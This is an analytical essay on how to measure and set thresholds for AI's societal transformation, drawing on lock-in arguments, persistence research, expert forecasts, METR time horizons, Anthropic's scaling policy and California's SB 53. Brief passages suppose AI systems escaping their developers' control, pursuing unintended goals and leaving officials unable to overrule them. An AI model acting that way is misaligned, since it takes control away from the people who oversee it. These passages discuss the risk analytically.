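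The institution would also need loyal staff. Unlike human officials, AI systems designed to carry out the constitution might not have goals of their own. But they would have to keep learning, which could gradually change their goals. Forethought, which retells the argument using the example of a dominant world power, explains that the institution could prevent this by reloading the original system to check its successors. Forethought compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

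Finally, the institution would have to survive threats from inside and outside. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it already has uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then build enough loyal machines to detect and stop any internal threat. They see few things that could still end it, mainly a powerful alien civilisation and the eventual exhaustion of usable resources.

They claim only that such stability would be feasible and say little about whether anyone would choose it. Even so, the argument has several problems.

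- It requires people to solve the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue intended goals, which nobody has yet done for very capable systems. Finnveden and colleagues reply that if people kept building more powerful AI without a solution, the likely result would be a world run by AI systems with other goals, and not a return to ordinary politics.
- A stored system from 2040 might misjudge the world of 2240, because it would have to rely on later systems to describe that world. It could detect disobedience more easily than a misleading briefing.
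- If several powers compete, each may have to change its AI systems to keep up, so the original goals could erode. Forethought thinks that binding treaties enforced by AI, or a lasting advantage for defenders over attackers, might keep even a divided world stable.
- Large organisations and old software tend to become rigid and full of faults. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that a world government would decay in this way, with no competitor to replace it.

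In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky listed the case for lock-in among the weakest parts of his argument that this century could be the most important in history, and called his earlier discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues' later paper is far more detailed, but its argument is still about machines that do not exist.

A regime is likely to last millions of years only if its combined risk of collapse from all causes is tiny. Suppose a regime has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, made up of 0.4 percentage points from succession disputes, 0.3 from revolt, 0.2 from foreign enemies and 0.1 from everything else. If AI eliminated the first three risks, the regime's half-life would rise from about 69 years to about 690. That would be an enormous political change, but a half-life of a million years requires a total yearly risk of less than one in 1.4 million,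 including the risk from causes nobody has thought of. Forecasters should therefore be much more confident in a claim that AI could multiply a regime's life by ten than in a claim about millions of years.

By Finnveden and colleagues' definition, a feature of society becomes locked in when uncertainty about how it will eventually turn out falls sharply. The feature need not exist yet, and society can keep changing in other ways. Researchers could at least measure this fall in uncertainty through forecasts. If p is the probability that a country will be a democracy in 2100, the variance of that yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p). A seizure of power that moved p from 50% to 10% would cut the variance from 0.25 to 0.09, or by 64%. Forethought expects the variance in the value of the long-term future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover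 by AI. This is a personal judgment, but others could make the same estimate every year and see whether it changes.

### Significance, persistence and contingency

*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) separates how much a change matters, how long it lasts, and whether it would have happened anyway. These need separate measures because a change that lasts a very long time may matter little, and one that matters a great deal may have been bound to happen. The framework applies to a feature of the world and an event that affected it. V is the total value the feature contributes, T is how long the feature lasts, and ΔV and ΔT are the differences the event made to each.

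significance = ΔV/ΔT

persistence = T

contingency = ΔT/T

Multiplying persistence, contingency and significance gives ΔV, the full difference that the event made. In the paper's example, a feature contributes 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value in four successive periods. Without the event, it would have existed only in the second and third periods, so the event adds the first and fourth. Persistence is 4, contingency is 1/2, and significance is 9/2, the average value of the two added periods. The product is 9, which matches the 1 + 8 units that the event added.

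Contingency is the factor people most easily forget. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed telephone papers at the US patent office on the same day in 1876. If Gray's version would have arrived a year after Bell's, Bell made a difference for only one of the 150 years of telephones, so his contribution has a contingency of 1/150. The telephone still transformed communication, so an analyst asking whether society changed can leave contingency out, but it matters to someone deciding what to fund or forbid.

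The framework measures value, which may be positive or negative, and people will disagree about it. An analyst who takes no view on whether a change is good could instead use its size, for example as a departure from the baseline. Multiplying size by duration would then give the same result for a 30% departure that lasts 10 years and a 3% departure that lasts 100 years. The analyst should therefore report the size and duration alongside the product, so that readers can distinguish a severe temporary shock from a mild lasting shift.

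MacAskill and colleagues also warn that under uncertainty, multiplying the average of each factor gives the wrong answer. Suppose a new AI rule is equally likely to last 2 years and do 10 units of harm a year, or to last 100 years and do 1 unit of harm a year. Its expected total harm is the average of 20 and 100, or 60. Multiplying the average yearly harm (5.5) by the average duration (51) gives about 280, almost five times the correct figure. The error arises because the more harmful version is also the shorter one. That pattern could be common, since people have more reason to reverse a change that hurts them badly.

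### What economic history has found

Economic historians have looked for changes that lasted centuries by comparing places today with the same places in the distant past. *Persistence* (Voth, 2020) surveys this work. Countries' income per head in 1500 explains about 20% of the variation in their income in 1998. Other studies link medieval self-government in Italian cities to civic behaviour and productivity now, and medieval pogroms to support for the Nazis.

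Voth also describes reversals. China and the Islamic world once led Europe in technology, and the sugar islands of the Caribbean were among the richest places on earth before their relative decline. South Korea and Italy were poor two generations ago. Averages across countries are therefore a poor guide to how long any particular advantage will last.

Identifying what persists is as important as measuring how long it persists. One study found that the age of early states predicts modern incomes much better when researchers look at where people's ancestors lived instead of where people live now. This helps explain why the United States is rich even though it had no state-like institutions until fairly recently, because most of its people descend from places that had them earlier. Another study found that technology in 1000 BC predicts incomes today, but Voth points out that it only weakly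 predicts incomes and technology at the time of Christ or Luther, which is a reason to doubt that the early technology caused today's incomes.

Morgan Kelly first raised a more general statistical objection in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). Neighbouring places resemble one another, so 250 towns may provide far fewer than 250 independent pieces of evidence. Many things also vary gradually across a map, such as from northern to southern Italy, so two unrelated variables can appear closely linked. In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly applied simple checks for such trends to 25 studies from leading journals and found that the effects typically shrank by more than half.

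Conley and Kelly (2024), in a paper that reuses the 2019 title, demonstrate the problem on invented data. They scattered 250 towns across a square and gave each a "historical" and a "modern" value. The two values were unrelated, but nearby towns had similar values of each. A standard analysis that ignored this similarity found a statistically significant link between the two in 38% of the trials, when the correct rate is about 5%.

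They then re-examined one leading result from each of 30 published studies. Adding simple controls for geographical trends made 11 of the results statistically insignificant. With their full method, which also allows for the similarity of neighbours, only two of the 30 were significant at the 5% level and two more at the 10% level. Conley and Kelly stress that this doesn't disprove the other 26. History may matter enormously or hardly at all, and we often can't tell which from the existing data.

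Researchers still disagree about how much of this work withstands criticism. Voth, writing before the 2024 paper, questioned the earlier criticisms and concluded that persistence is real. He accepted, though, that researchers sometimes try many combinations of variables until one works. *Persistence* (2023) re-analyses seven papers on effects passed down through families and finds "moderate evidence" for them. *Persistence and Historical Evidence* examines two studies that trace the rise of the Nazis to distant causes and reports historical and statistical errors. Arroyo Abad and Maurer (2021), in *History Never Really Says Goodbye*, credit the field with profound insights but think some of it has overcorrected for economists' earlier neglect of history.

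This literature supports the claim that some social changes leave traces for centuries, but it doesn't give forecasters a reliable estimate of how often changes reverse. Researchers usually start with an outcome and search for its roots, so changes that left no trace rarely enter the sample. Early studies of AI would also have trouble separating its effects from regional differences. If cities in one region adopt AI first and later grow faster, the region's other advantages could explain both, and adding more cities from that region would not remove the doubt.

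### The school bans of September 2026

The two largest school districts in the United States have recently tried to undo a small part of AI's spread. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*, published by Education Week in September 2026, reported that New York City had announced a ban on generative AI for elementary and middle school students, and that Los Angeles had announced a moratorium for all students.

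By the practical test, AI use in the classroom should be easy to reverse. Chatbots became common only four years ago, so almost every experienced teacher has taught without them, and the older books and lesson plans still exist. A district can also ban AI without waiting for other districts. But it has little power to stop students from using AI at home, so a ban might remove AI from classrooms and leave the amount of schoolwork done by AI almost unchanged.

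New York's rule allows a useful comparison because it covers eighth grade, the last year of middle school, but not ninth grade. Suppose that 50% of eighth-graders and 60% of ninth-graders used AI for schoolwork every week before the ban, and that a year later the figures were 30% and 62%. The gap would have grown from 10 to 32 percentage points, which would suggest that the ban cut use by about 22 points. Researchers would need to survey students anonymously, because students have a reason to deny breaking a rule, and ask about use at home as well as at school. Researchers can't make this comparison within the Los Angeles district, because its moratorium covers every grade.

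The bans may not last. New York blocked ChatGPT on school networks and devices in January 2023 and dropped that policy in May. Three months without a reversal is almost no evidence that the new rules will last, since even a policy with a 50% chance of ending each year would have an 84% chance of surviving its first three months. If New York drops its ban again because teachers have come to depend on AI, that would be evidence that AI's place in schools is becoming hard to undo. If it does so because parents fear their children will fall behind students elsewhere, that would suggest a coordination problem, which a statewide or national rule could still solve.

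## Combining the measures and setting thresholds

Suppose that by 2040 AI has changed the economy and warfare enormously but has barely changed politics or social life. On a scale from 1 (almost no change) to 10, an analyst gives these four dimensions 9, 9, 1 and 1. In another possible 2040, AI has changed all four moderately, and each gets a 5. The average is 5 in both cases, but hardly anyone would say the two societies had changed equally.

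The analyst can report the four results separately as a profile, combine them into one number with a weighted index, or ask experts to rate the change as a whole.

### How the averaging rule changes the verdict

An ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, adds the scores and divides by how many there are. A geometric mean multiplies them and takes a root, which for four scores is the fourth root:

(9 × 9 × 1 × 1)^(1/4) = 3

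Four 5s still give 5, so the geometric mean separates the two futures. Other simple rules separate them further.

| Rule | 9, 9, 1, 1 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | What a high result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 5 | 5 | A large total, however unevenly spread |
| Geometric mean | 3 | 5 | Substantial change in every dimension |
| Highest score | 9 | 5 | Extreme change somewhere |
| Lowest score | 1 | 5 | No dimension has escaped |

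The choice depends on whether a large change in one dimension makes up for a lack of change in another. In 2010 the United Nations switched its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income, from the arithmetic to the geometric mean, so that high income could no longer fully offset poor health. V-Dem's democracy index is a compromise, since half of it comes from multiplying its components and half from adding them. For societal change, the arithmetic mean is probably the worst of the four rules, because it measures neither how extreme the change is nor how many dimensions it affects.

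The geometric mean is also flawed because it depends on where the scale starts. If the analyst had numbered the same scale from 0 to 9, the uneven future would score 8, 8, 0 and 0, and its geometric mean would be 0.

Weights matter just as much. The arithmetic mean of the uneven future is 7.4 if the economy and the military each get 40% of the weight, but 2.6 if politics and social life each get 40%. Weights can also be set by accident, as they were when Morris anchored his index in the year 2000.

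A profile avoids these problems, and an analyst can still use a stated rule to reach an overall verdict. For example, a change might count as narrowly transformative if at least one dimension scores 8 or more, and as transformative if at least three score 6 or more. Scores of 9, 9, 1 and 1 would then meet only the narrow test, and four 5s would meet neither. The cut-offs are arbitrary, but readers can apply their own to the same profile. They couldn't do this with only an index, because the profile can't be recovered from it. The profile should also include the measurements behind each score, such as growth rates or the number of people a ruler needs, so that readers can check the scores.

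### Silver's Technological Richter Scale

The forecaster Nate Silver offered a common scale for expert judgment in his 2024 book *On the Edge*, modelled on the Richter scale for earthquakes. Each level represents ten times the impact of the one below, and inventions become rarer as the level rises. *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Silver's description of every level.

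| Level | Description | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | From a half-formed thought to an invention that somebody pays for | A family's private way of brining chicken (level 2) |
| 5 | Commercially successful and important in its category | A leading brand of windscreen wipers |
| 6 | A candidate for technology of the year | Post-it notes, the video recorder |
| 7 | A leading technology of the decade | Credit cards, social media |
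| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century | Cars, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | Changed the course of human history | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | Began a new epoch for the planet | Humans becoming the dominant species |

The tenfold steps have no clear unit. With earthquakes, each step means ten times the ground motion recorded by a seismograph and about 32 times the energy. No instrument records the impact of a technology, so two people who agree on level 8 may mean different quantities.

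The logarithmic design also affects averages. If 9, 9, 1 and 1 were levels on Silver's scale, the impacts would be 10⁹, 10⁹, 10 and 10 units. Their average is about 5 × 10⁸, or level 8.7. Four 5s would average level 5, which is one five-thousandth of that impact.

People also disagree about how to rank technologies. Silver puts nuclear weapons above electricity because they were the first invention that could have destroyed humanity, so he is counting what might have happened as well as what did. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone rank them below electricity because their effects were narrow. thezvi objects to Silver placing blockchain in the 7s, above the microwave oven at 6, and ran a poll in which blockchain lost heavily to level 6 inventions.

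Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* uses "Richter 10.0 AI" to mean AI and robots that can do nearly anything people can, along with better materials and manufacturing. This defines the top level mostly by capability, as Karnofsky's wage test does, whereas Silver defines it by effects.

### The panel's ratings for 2040

In spring 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked its members how likely AI was to reach each level from 5 to 10 by the end of 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, reports that experts on average gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, leaving 30% for lower levels. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers, at 34%, 23% and 8.5%. The panel's version of the scale puts the Industrial Revolution at level 9, so experts on average gave a change at least that large roughly a one-in-three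 chance.

The panel had first asked the question in summer 2025. The next table covers people who answered both times.

| Group | Mean level, summer 2025 | Mean level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. Experts also agreed more on a single level, as the share who considered level 8 the most probable grew from 38% to 53%.

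A mean level doesn't show how much the expected impact depends on the top of the scale. If each level represents ten times the impact of the level below, and all of the experts' remaining 30% is at level 7, then level 10 accounts for about 80% of the expected impact, although its probability is only 11%. A small error in that 11% would matter more than the whole rise in the mean, and few people can reliably tell an 11% chance from a 6% one.

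These ratings measure what respondents believe about 2040, on a scale that each has to interpret. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) states that the question "will not be resolved as it is inherently subjective", so the organisers could not reward accuracy and offered prizes for thoughtful explanations instead. The question also concerns AI's "net impact". One respondent may subtract harms from benefits while another adds them together as signs of change, so they would rate a technology that did enormous good and enormous damage very differently.

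The panel's forecast for mathematics is much easier to check than a Richter rating, because no future event could count against a Richter rating as clearly. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems chosen by the Clay Mathematics Institute. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and a quarter put it below 30%. To settle the question, the institute must report a solution. If people found it with AI's help, most of a group of five specialists must also agree that AI's part was original, important and probably indispensable. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven problems, so its proof in November 2026 already counts against the experts who thought such a result unlikely.

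The wording of even a carefully built survey can cause errors. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, examines another of the panel's questions. The panel's first report presented the result as a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the question had asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. An expert who believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it does not, should answer about 36% (0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%). The institute corrected its report, but nobody knows which question the respondents thought they were answering.

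In another survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded. A shift of 0.2 levels in the Richter ratings is small compared with this wording effect, although asking the same people the same question each time removes some of the problem. The close match between experts and superforecasters is only weakly reassuring, since both groups follow the same news and could share the same mistakes.

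### From a vague claim to a checkable one

Expert ratings are useful for summarising opinion, but settling a dispute requires a threshold that both sides accept in advance. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* raises the question of which metric would have shown computers replacing typists. A count of typists would have shown it, but GDP would not.

The same approach works for a claim such as "AI is replacing customer service workers". The claim has no date, place or quantity, so supporters could cite any dismissal as evidence for it, and critics could cite any vacancy as evidence against it. Making it checkable requires eight decisions.

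| Part | Question to settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | What should analysts count? | People who work as customer service representatives |
| Population | Whom does the claim cover? | Employees in the United States |
| Baseline | What would happen otherwise? | Employment keeps falling by 4.6% a year |
| Level | How large must the departure be? | At least 50% below the baseline |
| Duration | How long must it last? | Three annual surveys in a row |
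| Attribution | What must AI have contributed? | AI handles at least half the enquiries that the missing workers would have handled |
| Data source | Whose figures count? | The US Bureau of Labor Statistics for jobs, and an agreed survey of companies for enquiries |
| Date | When does the claim succeed or fail? | When the bureau publishes its figures for May 2032 |

The numbers come from official data that Murphy and colleagues supplied to the panel. The United States had 2,858,710 customer service representatives in May 2023 and 2,725,930 a year later, a fall of 4.6%. If that decline continued, about 2.05 million would remain in May 2030, and the threshold for that year would be half that, about 1.02 million. With a flat baseline, the threshold would be 1.36 million. Employment of 1.2 million would prove the claim under the flat baseline but not under the declining one, so both sides have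 to choose the baseline first.

This baseline may hide part of AI's effect because it treats the fall between 2023 and 2024 as normal. That fall came after ChatGPT appeared, so AI may have caused some of it. A trend from the years before 2022 would be better.

The attribution test also needs numbers. If the shortfall in May 2030 is a million workers, and each would have handled 10,000 enquiries a year, AI has to be handling at least 5 billion of those 10 billion enquiries a year. Without such a test, the claim could be judged true just because companies had moved their call centres abroad.

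Data errors are another risk. Murphy and colleagues admit that they showed panellists a 2024 total of 4.53 million for a group of manual jobs, instead of the correct 4.178 million. The error would have made annual growth appear to be 11% rather than 2.7%. Anyone who writes a threshold should save the original data and say what happens if the agency revises them, changes its categories or stops publishing.

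A claim about one occupation is far narrower than a claim about society. An analyst testing for transformative AI would set several thresholds for each dimension, perhaps starting from those proposed for growth, work, political power and military power, and then apply a rule such as "at least three of the four dimensions".

### How much of a change AI caused

Attribution is often the hardest part of a threshold to write, because causes can work together. Suppose AI and cheap energy each double a country's output, so that together they raise it from 1 to 4. Without AI, output would have reached only 2, so AI accounts for 2 of the 3 extra units. By the same reasoning, cheap energy also accounts for 2. The shares add up to 133%, and better data would not bring them down to 100%. A threshold is clearer if it compares the outcome with what would have happened without AI than if it refers to AI's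 "share".

Nobody can observe the world without AI, so any comparison with it has to be an estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked people to forecast the same events under different assumptions about AI progress. If forecasters gave an event a 12% chance under slow progress and a 20% chance under rapid progress, the difference of 8 percentage points would be roughly how much they thought rapid progress raised the event's chance. But this measures beliefs about causes, and a world with rapid progress might differ in other ways too, such as having more investment.

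Some thresholds don't require evidence that AI caused the change. A historian can establish whether society has changed before asking why, but a government that wants to regulate AI because of the change needs at least some evidence that AI contributed to it.

### False alarms and late alarms

A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change. Suppose economic growth averages 3% a year and is within 1.5 percentage points of that in about two-thirds of years. An analyst wants to know when average growth has risen to 7%, and considers three rules.

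| Alarm rule | Chance of a false alarm in 20 ordinary years | Average wait after a real change |
|---|---|---|
| One year above 6% | 37% | 1.3 years |
| Two years in a row above 6% | 1% | 3.1 years |
| Three years in a row above 6% | About 0.02% | 5.5 years |

These figures assume that growth in one year is independent of growth in the next. Real booms tend to last more than a year, so the second and third rules would cause more false alarms than the table shows.

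The right balance between late and false alarms depends on how people will respond to them. If a late alarm would do ten times as much harm as a false one, it makes sense to act once the probability of a real change passes 1 in 11, or about 9%. If the two would be equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. An analyst can set a low threshold for minor steps, such as collecting more data, and a high one for major steps, such as new taxes. The "mild" and "strong" cut-offs in Stanford's tracker allow for this.

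Every threshold also draws a sharp line through a gradual change, even though life at 30.1% growth is no different from life at 29.9%. One way to handle this is to write several reasonable versions of the same threshold and count how many the change meets. For a claim about breadth, the versions might require change in three of four dimensions, in 11 of 20 areas, and in 15 of 20 areas. A change that meets all three can fairly safely be called broad, while one that meets only one is a borderline case.

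### Time horizons as a threshold for capability

All of these thresholds concern outcomes, and by the time they are crossed it may be too late to act. Thresholds for what AI systems can do give earlier warning. The best-known measure of this is the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of software tasks, then fits a curve relating a model's success rate to the length of the task. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate, and METR also reports the length for 80%.

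Time horizons can grow quickly. When the expert panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. By 8 May a preview of Anthropic's Mythos had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

A threshold such as "a 50% time horizon of 40 hours" would be easy to write, with a quantity, a level and a data source, but it would be harder to tell when a model had passed it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) discusses an estimate of 12 hours with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours, which includes the 40-hour threshold. Estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) updated its tasks, its estimate of the time horizon's doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days, which implies a seventeenfold increase over one year instead of a tenfold one.

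A 50% success rate is also far below what most employers would accept. If a job consists of ten tasks and a model has an 80% chance of completing each, it completes the whole job only 11% of the time. With a 99% chance on each task, it would complete the job 90% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

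The tasks are tidier than most real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out, as METR itself does, that a computer can mark all of them, none involves working with or against other agents, and few include penalties for mistakes. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that data on work inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons, and that the gap between those horizons and the forecasts widened during 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, companies also now compete on their scores, which gives them a reason to train for the test. A time horizon is therefore a reasonable early warning about software work, but it can't show that machines are ready to take over a profession.

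### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a capability threshold with more parts. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet the policy's threshold for automated research. A single model could become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the company's models could begin to improve twice as fast, making two years of normal progress in one year.

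The second test covers most of the eight parts. Its baselines are the pace Anthropic would expect if AI made no significant contribution to research, and the fastest sustained pace the company has seen without such a contribution. For attribution, automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

Well-informed people still disagreed about whether Anthropic had met the threshold. In August the company reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the company's report, though most of the researchers involved leaned towards saying the threshold had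 not been crossed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, in a separate investigation, estimated that progress by October was 1.9 times as fast as before (range 1.5 to 2.8). According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thought that evidence showed the threshold had been passed.

Three gaps in the definition explain much of this disagreement.

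- It gives no rule for uncertainty. A central estimate of 1.9 is below 2, but the range extends well above it.
- The baseline is uncertain. METR warned that earlier progress may have been unusually slow. If an index that used to rise by 10 points a year now rises by 19, the factor is 1.9, but it is only 1.6 if the normal rate was really 12 points.
- "A substantial part" has no number. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and in the same example that would mean AI alone had raised the pace 1.7-fold.

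On 10 November Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this because it applies when the company "observe[s] or expect[s]" a doubling. Anthropic had good reason to include expectations, since it had admitted in an earlier filing that it noticed a past acceleration only afterwards. But a threshold that depends on forecasts is harder for outsiders to check, and the company withheld some of its forecasts.

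Companies can also change these thresholds. In March 2025, Anthropic split its earlier threshold into two, one for the ability to automate entry-level AI research and one for the ability to accelerate progress dramatically. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that in February 2026 the company dropped a rule requiring it to stop training if it reached a threshold without being sure of safety, and adopted more flexible responses. Anyone who cites a company's threshold should therefore give the version and date, and record separately what the company has promised to do when the threshold is met.

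### When institutions set the pace

Anthropic could meet its threshold for research long before anyone outside the company noticed a difference. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect such delays to be normal. They consider advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast the technology improves. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced.

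Medicine is one of their examples. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Drugs that succeeded between 2011 and 2020 took an average of 10.5 years from first trial to approval, according to figures in Murphy and colleagues. At that pace, a drug that entered trials in December 2026 would be approved in mid-2037, however quickly AI had designed it. An analyst who wanted earlier evidence of a revolution in medicine could set a threshold for the time from first trial to approval, such as an average of less than five years.

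The word "transformative" adds to the confusion. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. A person can therefore call AI normal and still expect it to reach level 8 on Silver's scale.

The strongest evidence against a general rule that institutions slow change comes from fields where few institutions stand in the way. Mathematics changed within months, partly because a computer can check a proof, and no clinical trial or building permit is needed. AI research may be similar, since developers can use their own models immediately. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles to further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, though Infobae reports that METR had little confidence in this conclusion. Second Thoughts goes much further and describes robots building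 an industrial economy in the asteroid belt, where they would need nobody's permission. That is speculative, but sufficiently capable AI might at least help people reform or bypass slow institutions.

Analysts can test Kapoor and colleagues' view by setting a capability threshold and an outcome threshold for the same activity and recording the time between them. For customer service, they could record when AI first resolved 90% of a fixed set of enquiries and when employment first fell to half its baseline. If the delays stay long as AI improves, institutions are determining the pace of change. If they shrink from one field to the next, capability is becoming the better predictor of outcomes.

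### Laws that wait for a single incident

Laws also use thresholds, but laws about harm from AI often tie them to one dramatic event. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

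This definition suits the law's purpose of preventing disasters. A single incident has a date, victims and a chain of causes that investigators can trace, so the definition largely avoids the problem of attribution. But it doesn't cover gradual change, however large the total becomes. If many separate AI-run frauds cost people $100 million a week, the losses would reach $5.2 billion in a year without any single incident coming near $1 billion. There would also be no incident to report if the labour share fell steeply over twenty years, or if elected officials slowly lost the ability to overrule the AI systems that advised them.

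Legislators could catch the frauds by adding up similar losses over 12 months. To catch the other two changes, they would need a threshold for a trend. For example, they could require a public inquiry whenever the labour share stayed at least five percentage points below its earlier trend for three years. Since an inquiry would punish nobody, it could begin before anyone had proved that AI was the cause.
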